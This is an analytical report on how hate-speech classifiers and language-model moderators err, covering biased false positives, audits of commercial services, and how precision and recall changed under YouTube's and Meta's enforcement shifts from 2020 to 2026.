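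The audit tested the *NaijaHate* team's published detector on Nigerian tweets, but Perspective came first, with an average precision of 5%. The detector that had scored 34% on one random sample of Nigerian tweets therefore scored 5% or less on another. Each sample had about 50 hateful tweets, and the labellers followed different definitions, which may explain some of the gap. But with a gap this large between two random samples from the same country, a platform can't assume that a detector will do as well on next month's posts as it did in one test.

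### Larger language models

GPT-3.5 did poorly on Nigerian tweets, but it was already an old model, and its prompt did not define hate speech. The language models in *HateDay* had only 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), far fewer than the leading models. Tonneau and colleagues therefore added OpenAI's GPT-5.1 to the 2026 audit and gave it a definition of hate speech and a list of typical forms. Much like the older detectors, it reached high recall only at very low precision.

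If 0.29% of tweets are hateful, a detector that finds 80% of them can wrongly flag no more than one in 430 harmless tweets if half its flags are to be correct. For 90% of its flags to be correct, it can wrongly flag no more than one in 3,900.

The result probably understates what GPT-5.1 could do. The researchers prompted it to answer only 0 or 1, so they couldn't raise the threshold or rank the tweets for review, which is where the older detectors were most useful. They also told it to count "subtle or implicit negativity" toward a group, while the labellers were looking for direct attacks and incitement to violence, so some of the false positives may have fitted the definition in the prompt. The model also didn't see the conversation around a tweet. Developers have released stronger models since. *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation* (2026) also scores moderation models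 on a random group of posts, separately from moderated ones.

Other recent tests of language models had similar results, though none used a random sample. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025), models that judged single sentences often found more than 85% of the harmful ones, but their precision was often below 30%. They frequently labeled 60 to 70% of sentences harmful when the true share was between 10% and 40%. A model that flags 65% of sentences when 25% are harmful must wrongly flag at least 53% of the harmless ones, which would make it useless on a live platform.

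Larger models may be more cautious about flagging posts. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) cites a study of moderation in online communities in which larger language models had higher precision than recall, while smaller ones had higher recall than precision. GPT-5.1 had higher recall than precision on random tweets, but the two findings are compatible because its precision would have been much higher on a dataset with more hate speech.

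*Simulating Hate Speech Cascades with Multi-LLM Agents* (2026) used GPT-4o to check widely shared Bluesky posts for hate speech and compared its labels with the researchers' own on 133 of them. Only three of these posts were hateful. GPT-4o found one of the three and wrongly flagged a satirical post that mocked Islamophobic reasoning. Its accuracy was 97.7%, the same as a program that flagged nothing. Three hateful posts are too few to estimate recall, and the researchers kept manual inspection in their procedure.

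Better models won't remove every error, because people disagree about many of the tweets. Of 423 tweets that ended up with the label "hateful" in the audit, 103 had been called hateful by all three labellers, 151 by two and 169 by only one. Those 169 got their final label only after a discussion or a review by the study's first author. A model that always sided with the majority of the three labellers would have missed them, for a recall of 60%.

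## Whose harmless posts are wrongly flagged most often

Classifiers wrongly flag some people's posts more often than others', and a single false positive rate from a random sample of posts in a language doesn't show the difference. A harmless post is more likely to be flagged if its author writes in African American English, uses a slur affectionately for their own group, mentions that someone is gay, Jewish or Muslim, or quotes hate speech to condemn it. Many of these people belong to the groups that rules against hate speech are meant to protect.

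### A dialect that labellers misread

Many Black Americans, and some other people, use a dialect called African American English (AAE). In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report, for example, that Perspective gave "I saw him yesterday" a toxicity score of 6%, but gave "I saw his ass yesterday", which means the same in AAE, a score of 95%.

They then trained a classifier on Davidson's tweets and estimated each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. The classifier marked 46.3% of the inoffensive AAE tweets as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English and 17.9% overall. Accuracy was higher for AAE (94.3%) than for white-aligned English (87.5%), probably because the labellers had called so many AAE tweets offensive that a classifier could usually match their labels by marking AAE tweets as offensive.

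Some of those labels were probably wrong. Sap and colleagues asked new labellers about a sample of 1,351 tweets. Without further information, labellers said an AAE tweet could offend someone 42.5% of the time. Labellers who had first been prompted to consider that the author was probably Black said so 30.1% of the time. Some of the prompted group may only have wanted to avoid seeming prejudiced. But if the original labellers did misread the dialect, some of the classifier's "correct" flags were false, and the true rate for AAE was higher than 46.3%. The researchers didn't train a classifier on the new labels, so the experiment doesn't show how many false flags prompting labellers this way would prevent or how much it would reduce recall.

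The bias in Davidson's data was in the label "offensive". The same classifier wrongly labeled only 0.8% of AAE tweets as hate speech, compared with 3.8% of white-aligned ones. A platform that acted only on the "hate" label would therefore have wrongly flagged AAE tweets less often than white-aligned ones, but a platform that also hid "offensive" posts would have wrongly flagged AAE tweets far more often. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* reports systematic racial bias in all five Twitter datasets it examined, so the problem was not confined to Davidson's data.

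On a larger dataset, Sap and colleagues found that a classifier wrongly called 26.0% of AAE tweets abusive, compared with 4.5% of white-aligned ones. On a platform with 100,000 harmless posts, a tenth of them in AAE, those rates would give:

| | Harmless posts | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| African American English | 10,000 | 2,600 | 26% |
| White-aligned English | 90,000 | 4,050 | 4.5% |
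| All | 100,000 | 6,650 | 6.65% |

The overall false-flag rate is almost the same as the 6.6% that Sap and colleagues measured, and it is a quarter of the rate for posts in African American English (AAE). People who write in AAE produce 10% of the harmless posts but receive 39% of the false flags.

### Sentences that differ by a word or two

Real posts differ in many ways at once, so it is hard to tell why a classifier flagged one of them. *HateCheck* isolates the cause by pairing each harmless sentence with a hateful one that is as similar as possible, such as "I love immigrants" and "I hate immigrants". A classifier that flags both is evidently reacting to the word "immigrants" rather than to the sentence's meaning. The suite has 3,728 short sentences in 29 tests, 11 of which contain only harmless sentences. It includes only sentences on which at least four of five labellers agreed with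 the intended label, so disputed definitions can't explain many of the errors.

They tested Perspective in December 2020, along with a BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets. The table shows how often each wrongly flagged harmless sentences:

| Harmless sentence | Perspective | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| Swearing that attacks nobody | 2% | 1% |
| Neutral mention of a group | 16% | 79% |
| Praise for a group | 46% | 78% |
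| Reclaimed slur | 72% | 60% |
| Counter-speech that quotes hate | 84% | 73% |
| Negated hate ("No [group] deserves to die") | 96% | 87% |

Perspective distinguished harmless swearing from hateful swearing, but not reclaimed slurs from hateful ones. It flagged 72% of the sentences with reclaimed slurs and only 66% of those with hateful slurs. The two tests don't use exactly the same slurs, but the result suggests that the slur largely determined the score.

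Results also depended on the training labels. The BERT model trained on Davidson's tweets classified 89.5% of the reclaimed uses of a variant of the N-word as not hateful, while one trained on another dataset flagged all of them. Davidson's labellers had an "offensive" category for such tweets, and *HateCheck* counted that category as harmless.

SiftNinja, another commercial service, wrongly flagged only 4% of the negated sentences, but it found only 9% of the hateful ones. Results on invented sentences like these identify weaknesses but don't predict error rates on a platform. The test for reclaimed slurs exists only in English. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), which covers ten languages, left it out because most of them had no direct equivalent.

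### An audit of five commercial services

Many websites use another company's classifier instead of building their own. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five of these services, from Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Jigsaw, the Google subsidiary that makes Perspective. They sent more than five million queries between March and August 2024. They could see only the scores that came back, because the companies disclose little about how the classifiers work.

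The researchers used four English datasets with roughly equal numbers of hateful and harmless texts. Civil Comments has fairly long comments written by people, and HateXplain has short posts. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) and ToxiGen concentrate on implicit hate, which insults a group through stereotypes or irony instead of slurs. A language model wrote much of ToxiGen. Each cell gives the false positive rate, followed by the share of hateful texts that the service missed:

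| | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 8% / 8% | 44% / 20% | 13% / 25% | 7% / 52% |
| Google | 58% / 2% | 77% / 4% | 50% / 22% | 39% / 36% |
| Microsoft | 20% / 28% | 61% / 10% | 32% / 42% | 16% / 64% |
| OpenAI | 17% / 26% | 41% / 9% | 9% / 53% | 6% / 54% |
| Perspective | 3% / 21% | 42% / 21% | 22% / 55% | 1% / 75% |

(For OpenAI on ToxiGen, the paper prints a miss rate of 33.2%, which doesn't fit its own accuracy figure of 70.3%. The 54% here follows from the accuracy.)

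No service did well on all four datasets. Perspective wrongly flagged 3% of harmless texts in Civil Comments, which Perspective's developer, Jigsaw, published, and 42% in HateXplain. Even with the 3% rate, Perspective's precision would be only about 19% on a platform where 1% of comments are hateful, and the precision of Google's service would be less than 2%.

Some of these errors come from the choice of threshold. On ToxiGen, Perspective ranked hateful texts above harmless ones more reliably than Amazon's service did, but it missed more of the hateful ones, so a lower threshold would have suited it better. On HateXplain, Google's ranking was barely better than chance, so no threshold would separate hateful posts from harmless ones well.

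False positive rates are much higher for sentences about some groups than they are overall. On ToxiGen, Google's service wrongly flagged 39% of harmless sentences overall but up to 99% of those about some groups, and the rates were highest for sentences about Jews and disabled people. Of 400 sentences about Jews, half of them harmless, the service flagged 385.

For most groups, the paper reports a version of AUC instead of error rates. AUC is the probability that a random hateful text scores higher than a random harmless one, so random guessing would score 50%. On Civil Comments, four of the five services had their two lowest results for comments about Black people and LGBTQ people. Perspective scored 87% and 86% for these groups and 98% for Latinos. The paper's text, however, lists Black people among the groups moderated most accurately. A low AUC shows that a service confuses hateful and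 harmless texts about a group, but not which error is more common.

### Group names as evidence of hate

Hartmann and colleagues swapped the names of groups to test whether the names were causing these errors. They compared the scores of sentences such as "Being gay is great" and "Being straight is great", using 34 pairs of words in about 35,000 pairs of sentences. Words for LGBTQ people raised the scores in every service, and "gay" had a particularly strong effect, adding 0.24 on average on a scale from 0 to 1. Amazon's scores rose most for words about Muslims and Jews. OpenAI's service was the least biased overall. Words for Latinos often produced lower scores than "white".

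Naming a group raised the scores of harmless sentences more than those of hateful ones, which usually score high already and can't go much higher. Group names therefore add more to false positives than to recall.

Classifiers probably learn this from their training data. The HateXplain sentences used for the swaps each contained an ordinary word for a minority, and labellers had marked 85% of them as hateful. Among the sentences with words for Muslims, it was 97%. A classifier trained on such a collection would score well on it by treating "Muslim" as a sign of hate, but most posts with that word on a platform are harmless. The companies don't publish their training data, so outsiders can't check whether this happened.

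Hartmann and colleagues also read 928 of the false positives from HateXplain and ToxiGen and sorted them by type. Neutral mentions of a group made up 27% of Microsoft's errors, 20% of Amazon's and 6% of Perspective's. Google's most common errors, at 35%, were descriptions of hateful events or topics. Counter-speech accounted for 6 to 9% of each service's errors. Reclaimed slurs made up 10% of OpenAI's errors but none of Google's or Perspective's.

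These are shares of each service's errors, so they depend on what the datasets contain. If a dataset has hardly any reclaimed slurs, a service that flags every one will still have few errors of this type, so Perspective's 0% is compatible with the 72% it scored on *HateCheck*. The readers also concluded that some flags were right and the dataset's labels wrong, including 13% of Perspective's supposed false positives.

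The same reliance on group names explains many of the misses. Implicit hate made up 19 to 28% of the missed texts that the researchers read, and other missed texts called a group by an unusual name that the service didn't recognize.

### Quoting hate in order to condemn it

Philosophers distinguish between using words and mentioning them. Someone who writes that Jews are greedy uses a stereotype, while someone who replies that this claim goes back to the Middle Ages only mentions it. Counter-speech often has to mention the hateful words it opposes. Tonneau's team found that detectors wrongly flagged such tweets in random samples too.

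In *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024), Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues tested classifiers on hateful statements and on replies that human experts had written to them. Perspective wrongly flagged 21% of the replies, compared with 11% for GPT-3.5 and 9% for GPT-4. Perspective's rate was much lower than the 84% it had on *HateCheck*, although both tests used its score for identity attacks. *HateCheck*'s sentences are short and consist largely of the hateful phrase, while many of the experts' replies contain a longer argument. Jigsaw may also have improved Perspective between the two tests.

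When asked directly whether a statement used or mentioned hateful language, GPT-4 misclassified 20% of the mentions as uses. It wrongly flagged 12% of replies that defended Jews, 5% of those that defended Muslims and 1% of those that defended women.

Gligorić and colleagues then wrote a prompt to help GPT-4 distinguish use from mention. It defined both terms, gave examples, and asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The share of counter-speech that GPT-4 wrongly flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while recall fell from 80.0% to 77.6%. Examples alone cut the false positive rate to 5.0% and reduced recall by at most about one percentage point.

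For every 1,000 counter-speech replies and 1,000 hateful posts, the full prompt would prevent about 73 false flags and cause 24 extra misses. It would prevent more errors than it causes if counter-speech were at least a third as common as hate speech. The paper doesn't measure how the prompt affects other harmless posts, and it warns that people could disguise hate speech as counter-speech to avoid being flagged.

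### Language models that disagree

Whether a harmless post gets flagged also depends on which model the platform uses. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large) and three moderation services (from OpenAI, Mistral and Jigsaw) on the same 1.3 million artificial sentences. Each sentence combined a stock phrase with one of 125 groups, so that versions of a sentence differed only in the group named.

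On the hateful sentences, average scores ranged from 0.51 for Perspective to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences attacking "woke people", they ranged from 0.42 to 0.94. Part of this spread reflects different scales rather than different verdicts, since OpenAI's service appears to flag at about 0.40 and Mistral's at about 0.63. Part also comes from how hate speech is defined, because many rules against it don't protect political groups.

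The harmless sentences are more informative about false flags. Most systems gave positive sentences without slurs average scores below 0.02, but Perspective and Mistral's service gave them about 0.1. Mistral's service scored praise for white nationalists above 0.99, while OpenAI's gave it 0.02. A classifier that reacts so strongly to a group's name could also flag a reporter who writes about white nationalists, although the praise itself might well break a platform's rules against extremism.

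The systems also disagreed about slurs in friendly sentences, such as "All [slur] are great people". When the slur was one for Black people, Claude gave these sentences scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave them scores between 0.02 and 0.14. Fasching and Lelkes treat these sentences as implicit hate speech, which is reasonable if the speaker is an outsider, but a member of the group could be reclaiming the slur. The text alone doesn't show which is the case, so Claude's approach would flag many innocent users and OpenAI's would miss some real abuse.

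Telling a model who is speaking creates a different problem, because its verdict can then change with the speaker's ethnicity. The first version of *Who Speaks Matters* (2024) added hints about the speaker's ethnicity, stated outright or conveyed through dialect, and counted how often four language models changed their verdicts. The published version (Malik, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the share of changed verdicts varied by ethnicity and that larger models were more robust. A changed verdict isn't necessarily a mistake, because the speaker's identity should matter when a post uses a reclaimed slur.

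*xList-Hate* (2026) concludes from a review of earlier work that language models have no "single, stable notion of hate speech". A platform that switches models may therefore change which users it wrongly flags, even if its written rules stay the same.

### Why groups can't have equal rates of everything

A platform that wants to treat groups equally must decide which rate to equalize. Suppose that 2% of posts about Muslims and 0.5% of posts about Buddhists are hateful, and that a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false positive rate of 1% for both. Among 10,000 posts about each group, it would do as follows:

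| | Posts about Muslims | Posts about Buddhists |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts | 200 | 50 |
| Correct flags | 160 | 40 |
| False flags | 98 | about 100 |
| Precision | 62% | 29% |

The error rates are equal, but a flag on a post about Buddhists is much less likely to be correct because a smaller share of those posts are hate speech. Precision depends on prevalence, so if a classifier has the same recall and false positive rate for two groups but prevalence differs, its precision must also differ, unless it makes no false positives or finds no hate speech.

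The platform could raise precision for posts about Buddhists to 62% by using a better classifier or a stricter threshold, though a stricter threshold would lower recall somewhat. If recall stayed at 80%, the false positive rate for these posts would have to fall to 0.25%. A harmless post about Muslims would then be four times as likely to be flagged as one about Buddhists. To equalize both precision and the false positive rate, the platform would have to let recall differ between the two groups. With precision at 29% and a false positive rate of 1% for both, it would find 80% of the hate speech against Buddhists but only 20% of that against Muslims.

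The false positive rate affects innocent users, while precision matters more to a moderator deciding how far to trust a flag. But this conflict doesn't justify the gaps that Sap's and Hartmann's teams measured. A classifier that relied less on dialect or on the names of groups could wrongly flag fewer posts by the worst-affected users without flagging more of anyone else's.

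## How YouTube and Meta changed what they remove, 2020 to 2026

YouTube and Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, have both shifted the balance between recall and precision since 2020. Neither company publishes all the counts needed to calculate its error rates, and most of the figures they publish combine all rules, from nudity to spam. These figures still allow rough estimates of the errors each shift caused.

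### YouTube without most of its reviewers

In March 2020, when the pandemic kept most of its reviewers at home, YouTube let software remove more videos that no person had checked. It warned uploaders that some of these videos would break no rule. For violent extremism and child safety, YouTube accepted lower accuracy in order to miss less, and removals in those areas more than tripled. Its transparency reports give these totals for all rules together:

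| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated after an appeal | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Share of removals appealed | 2.7% | 2.9% |
| Share of appeals that succeeded | 25% | 49% |

Uploaders appealed about the same share of removals as before, but their appeals succeeded twice as often. The second quarter had 159,000 more appeals and 119,000 more reinstatements than the first. If both would otherwise have stayed at first-quarter levels, about three in four of the additional appeals were justified.

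Reinstatements give only a lower limit for wrongful removals, here 1.4% of all removals. If the appealed videos had been a random sample of the removed ones, 49% of removals, or about 5.6 million videos, would have been wrongful. That is surely too high, because people who know they broke a rule have less reason to appeal. The true rate is somewhere between 1.4% and 49%.

YouTube reduced the effect of its mistakes by generally not issuing strikes, which can cost users their channel, for videos that no person had reviewed. In September 2020, Neal Mohan, then its chief product officer, told the Financial Times that human reviewers were taking back some of the work because the automated systems had been less precise.

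### Lower thresholds in the Middle East

In October 2021, Politico reported that Facebook's software for detecting terrorist content had wrongly deleted non-violent Arabic content 77% of the time. The figure came from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook employee, had copied.

The figure almost certainly means that 77% of the posts the software deleted were harmless, for a precision of 23%. Taken literally, it is a false positive rate, which would mean that the software deleted 77% of all non-violent Arabic posts and left hardly any Arabic on Facebook. Precision doesn't measure how likely an ordinary Arabic post was to be deleted. If the software had deleted 100,000 posts out of a billion, for example, it would have wrongly deleted about one harmless post in 13,000.

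Two years later, Meta deliberately made its software more sensitive in the same region. The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta normally hid comments that its software rated at least 80% likely to be hostile. After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, Meta lowered the threshold to 40% for much of the Middle East, and then to 25% for comments from the Palestinian territories.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, about three in four comments that scored just above 25% were harmless. Precision over all hidden comments would have been above 25%, because many had higher scores.

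A surge in hate speech can justify part of such a cut. If the ratio of hostile to harmless comments rose tenfold after the classifier was trained, a comment with a score of 25% would now have odds of about 3.3 to 1 of being hostile. That is a probability of 77%, close to the old threshold of 80%. This reasoning holds only if hostile comments rose that much in the Palestinian territories and harmless comments about the war didn't start to resemble hostile ones. Regardless of the size of the surge, a Palestinian's comment with a score of 30% disappeared, while the same comment from a neighbouring country with the 40% threshold stayed up.

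### Meta's change of course in January 2025

On 7 January 2025, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that Meta would move in the opposite direction. He acknowledged that it would "catch less bad stuff" but said it would also take down fewer innocent people's posts and accounts.

Meta changed what it removes mainly because of the number of mistakes it was making. According to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company was removing millions of pieces of content every day in December 2024, and one or two in ten of those removals may have been wrong. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks. Meta also wrote that its enforcement systems had grown more complex.

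Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems and in some cases required several layers of review before a removal. It turned off systems that made too many mistakes and worked on improving them, and it gave other classifiers additional signals. Its software continued to search for illegal content and the most serious violations. For less serious violations, Meta relied more on user reports before acting.

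Waiting for reports can raise precision even if the classifier doesn't improve, because reported posts contain a larger share of violations. If 20% of reported posts were hateful, the invented classifier's precision on them would rise from 15% to 82%. But the classifier can then find only hateful posts that somebody has reported, and most of the hateful tweets in Tonneau and colleagues' audit of Twitter had drawn no early reaction from readers.

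Meta also narrowed its hate-speech rules, which it renamed "hateful conduct". It began to allow, for example, claims that gay or transgender people are mentally ill. Removal figures from before and after January 2025 therefore reflect different rules. Removing such a claim is now a false positive, and leaving it up no longer counts as a miss.

Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025. That would be a large gain for innocent users, but fewer mistakes don't by themselves mean better precision. If a company makes 15 mistakes in 100 removals and then halves both numbers, it makes 7.5 mistakes in 50 removals, and precision is still 85%. Meta did record fewer removals across a range of policy areas, along with fewer appeals and fewer restored posts.

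### One removal in ten, one post in a thousand

Meta first published worldwide precision figures in December 2025. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put precision above 90% on Facebook and above 87% on Instagram for July to September. By the end of June 2026, the averages were about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to its *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

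The December 2024 figure of one or two mistakes in every ten removals means a precision of 80 to 90%, so Facebook's 91% could represent anything from almost no change to half as many mistakes per removal. Instagram improved more clearly within the new series, from above 87% to about 92%.

In the same December 2025 report, Meta said that about one in ten of the items it removed was removed by mistake, and that these mistaken removals made up less than one in 1,000 of all the items people produced. The first figure is one minus precision, and the second is close to the false positive rate.

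The second figure could still mean many wrongful removals, because Meta counted "hundreds of billions" of items in the quarter. If there were 300 billion, one in 1,000 would be 300 million wrongful removals in three months, or more than 3 million a day. The true number may be much lower, since Meta gave only a ceiling. If Meta removed 3 million items a day, the low end of what "millions" could mean, and one removal in ten was a mistake, it would have wrongly removed 27 million items in the quarter, or about one in 11,000.

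For a user, the share of all posts is the more natural measure. At the ceiling of one wrongful removal per 1,000 posts, someone who writes 1,000 posts and comments can expect one on average. But the risk varies between groups, and someone with four times the average risk, like the writers of African American English in Sap and colleagues' test, would expect four.

The share of removals that were correct is more useful for deciding whether to trust a removal than the share of all posts treated correctly. A user who learns only that Meta has removed a friend's post should put the chance that it broke a rule at around nine in ten. Knowing that 999 posts in 1,000 were treated correctly doesn't help the user estimate that chance.

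A three-month average can also hide a brief rise in errors. Meta disclosed in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that a bug had more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" in late 2025. It did not say how many people this affected.

Meta calculates precision from removals alone. If hidden comments don't count as removals, Meta could hide thousands of harmless comments at 25% certainty without changing its published precision. Demoting a post so that few people see it wouldn't change the figure either.

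### What Meta publishes about hateful conduct

The 91% precision figure covers all of Facebook's rules, so precision for hateful conduct could be far lower. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 removals are for hateful conduct and half of these are wrong. If 80 of the other 980 removals are also wrong, precision is 50% for hateful conduct and 91% overall. The weighted averages on Davidson's tweets had the same problem.

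Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* gives five measures separately for hateful conduct: prevalence, the amount of content acted on, the proactive rate, appeals and restored posts. It does not report precision or recall. The number of restored posts is a lower limit on wrongful removals, as it is at YouTube, but it also falls when people stop appealing or Meta removes less. EU law requires some separate reporting on automated moderation.

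Outsiders can't calculate recall from the other measures either. They would need the number of hateful posts on the platform, but Meta's prevalence figure is the share of views that go to hateful posts. Two platforms with the same prevalence could have very different numbers of hateful posts.

Meta defines its proactive rate as the share of violating content it acted on that it found before anyone reported it. The rate leaves out hateful posts that nobody removed, so it does not measure recall. The two are easy to confuse because the proactive rate is often high and both concern how much the software finds.

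Suppose a platform has 1,000 hateful posts. Its software removes 95 of them, and the platform removes 5 more after users report them. The proactive rate is then 95%, although recall is only 10%. If the software improves and removes 400, and user reports lead to another 100 removals, recall rises to 50% but the proactive rate falls to 80%.

Even false positives can raise the proactive rate. If the software in the first case had removed another 100 posts, all harmless, and nobody had noticed the mistake, it would have made 195 of the 200 removals, a rate of 97.5%. The rate does show how much a platform depends on users to report posts. It was bound to fall when Meta began waiting for reports, and it fell in a range of policy areas in early 2025. That fall alone doesn't show how much more hate speech stayed online.

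### How many correct removals Meta gave up

On 9 June 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate published *Safety Off*, a report based partly on Meta's own data. The Center is a campaign group that had predicted a surge in abuse when Meta changed course. According to Ynet's *Meta reduced content moderation and threats of violence, hate speech jumped fourfold*, Meta's systems proactively removed 35 million items in the six months before the change and 17.2 million in the six months after. Public reports rose from 3 million to 3.5 million. According to Security Management's *Violent Threats on Facebook Quadruple Against U.S. Congressmen*, Meta scaled back its proactive searches for hateful conduct, bullying and harassment, and violence and incitement.

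If the 3 million and 3.5 million are removals that followed a report, total removals fell from 38 million to 20.7 million, and the proactive rate from 92% to 83%. Suppose further that 15% of the removals were wrong before the change, the middle of Meta's estimate, and 10% afterwards. The costs and benefits would then be roughly these:

| | Six months before | Six months after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
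| Removals | 38.0 million | 20.7 million | −17.3 million |
| Wrongful removals | 5.7 million | 2.1 million | −3.6 million |
| Correct removals | 32.3 million | 18.6 million | −13.7 million |

On these assumptions, Meta gave up almost four correct removals for each wrongful one it avoided. The true ratio may have been lower, because some of the lost removals would no longer have been correct under the narrower rules, and Meta's error rate for these kinds of content may have been higher than its average. The ratio may also have been higher, if people posted more abuse once they expected Meta to leave it up.

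Whether four to one is a bad trade-off depends on which posts stayed up. A mild insult read by three people does less harm than a wrongful removal during an election, but a call to murder a politician can do much more harm.

Meta defends itself by saying that users were hardly more exposed to violations. It reported that prevalence stayed largely the same for most of its rules in early 2025, and it did not list hateful conduct among the exceptions then or in its later reports. If removals fell by nearly half and views of hate speech didn't rise, perhaps few people had seen the posts that Meta used to remove, or many of those posts had been harmless.

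But Meta measures prevalence under its current rules, so a narrower rule lowers the figure even when users see the same posts. Changes in labelling also affect it. Meta partly attributed increases in the prevalence of nudity and bullying in late 2025 to new training for the reviewers who label its samples. In March 2026, Meta announced that AI tools would help measure prevalence in its next reports, another change in method. Because prevalence is so low, even rare labelling errors can make up much of the measured figure, as Dobi and colleagues calculated for Pinterest.

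The exceptions Meta lists in each report can also accumulate. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook was 0.06 to 0.07% at the end of 2024 and about 0.09% a quarter later. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 0.20 to 0.21%, around three times the original level. Meta attributed the changes to how much of this content people shared, new labelling methods, its detection technology and world events. For the first increase, it also cited its "ongoing work to reduce enforcement mistakes". So in at least one case, though not for hate speech, Meta itself linked higher precision to users seeing more violating content.

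### Hateful comments to members of Congress

The main part of *Safety Off* covers nearly 8 million Facebook comments addressed to 100 members of the US House of Representatives, half Republicans and half Democrats. Two OpenAI language models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.1, identified the abusive ones. Hateful comments, which used slurs or stereotypes about race, religion, sex or sexuality, rose from 6,900 in the six months before Meta's change to more than 30,000 in the six months after.

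The total number of comments also rose, from 2.2 million to 5.6 million. Ynet notes that Meta had begun to recommend political content more actively in the same period. Dividing by the number of comments changes the results considerably:

| | Before | After | Growth in number | Per 1,000 comments, before | Per 1,000 comments, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful comments | 6,900 | 30,000 | 4.3 times | 3.1 | 5.4 |
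| Violent threats | 1,800 | 7,600 | 4.2 times | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| Bullying and harassment | 15,700 | 39,900 | 2.5 times | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| All abuse | 24,000 | 78,000 | 3.3 times | 10.9 | 13.9 |

Hateful comments rose by about 70% as a share of all comments, and harassment didn't rise. The politicians still received more than four times as many hateful comments as before, and the count is what matters to the person reading them. But the share is better evidence about Meta's enforcement, because a busier page attracts more comments of every kind.

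The language models made mistakes too. Ynet reports an accuracy of about 79%, based on manual checks. This is probably the share of flagged comments that the checkers agreed were abusive, or the result of a test on a sample rich in abuse. It can't be the share of all 7.8 million comments that the models labelled correctly, because that would mean 1.6 million mistakes. The models marked only about 102,000 comments as abusive, so almost all of those mistakes would have to be missed abuse.

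If 79% was the precision for hateful comments, and the models wrongly flagged the same share of harmless comments in both periods, the real increase was larger than it appears in the table. About 2.1 in every 1,000 comments would have been hateful before and 4.4 after. A constant rate of false flags makes an increase in hate speech look smaller. False flags could create the appearance of an increase only if harmless comments changed, for instance because people argued more about immigration and mentioned ethnic groups more often.

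Weaker enforcement alone probably doesn't explain the rise. Such a collection would normally miss comments that Meta has removed, so researchers find more hateful comments when Meta removes fewer. But even ending all removals could have raised the share of hateful comments by 70% only if Meta had previously removed at least four in ten of them. Tonneau and colleagues found that Twitter's recall was at most 20%, and ending all removals from that level would raise the share by only 25%. If Meta's recall was similar, people must also have been posting more hate. The second period began with a new presidency, and some users may have felt encouraged by the new rules.

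Meta questioned the center's conclusions and pointed to its own figures, which showed that the prevalence of hate speech was stable throughout 2025. Both could be right, because comments on 100 politicians' pages are a tiny part of what people see on Facebook, and the center may have counted some comments that Meta now permits. Many of the comments quoted as examples reportedly disappeared shortly before the report came out, which suggests that at least those broke Meta's rules.

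The Anti-Defamation League, a Jewish civil rights organisation, conducted a similar study in early 2025. It collected 337,763 comments from the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress and scored them with its own antisemitism classifier and with Perspective. Comments on those pages are likely to mention Jews often, which can raise the scores of harmless ones, so researchers need to check such counts by hand on the same pages before treating them as counts of hate speech.

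If Meta waits for reports, its recall depends heavily on how it handles them. Fox Business' *ADL warns Meta policy shift could hurt ad revenue* describes another investigation, in which researchers reported hateful and extremist content to Instagram, and Instagram removed 7% of it. The researchers chose the content by their own standards, so the other 93% didn't necessarily break Meta's rules.

### Language models in place of reviewers

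Moving a threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other, while a better classifier can reduce both. Meta hopes that large language models will do this. In early 2025, it was using them to take almost certainly harmless posts out of its review queues. This can't cause a wrongful removal, and it means that a larger share of the remaining posts are violations.

In March 2026, Meta began to let more advanced models make enforcement decisions. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) gives early results. For adult sexual solicitation, the models caught more than twice as many violations as people did, with an error rate over 60% lower. They also stopped 5,000 attempts a day to steal login details that no review team had caught, and reduced user reports of impersonated celebrities by 80%. Meta gives no result for hateful conduct, where reviewers often disagree about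 the right answer, so these gains may not carry over.

By June, language models had replaced people for about half of all review requests at Meta, according to Financial Times reporting cited by Wallace (2026) in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It’s automating more anyway*. For some kinds of violation, Meta aimed to automate at least 90% by the end of the year.

Meta's main evidence is that the new systems make 13% fewer mistakes than people and find 10% more violations. It hasn't made clear whether "mistakes" means only wrongful removals or also missed violations, and the difference is large. Suppose that human reviewers handle a set of posts with 1,000 violations. They find 800 and wrongly remove 100 harmless posts. A language model with Meta's improvements would do as follows:

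| | Human reviewers | Model, if "mistakes" are wrongful removals | Model, if "mistakes" include misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations found | 800 | 880 | 880 |
| Violations missed | 200 | 120 | 120 |
| Harmless posts removed | 100 | 87 | 141 |
| Precision | 89% | 91% | 86% |

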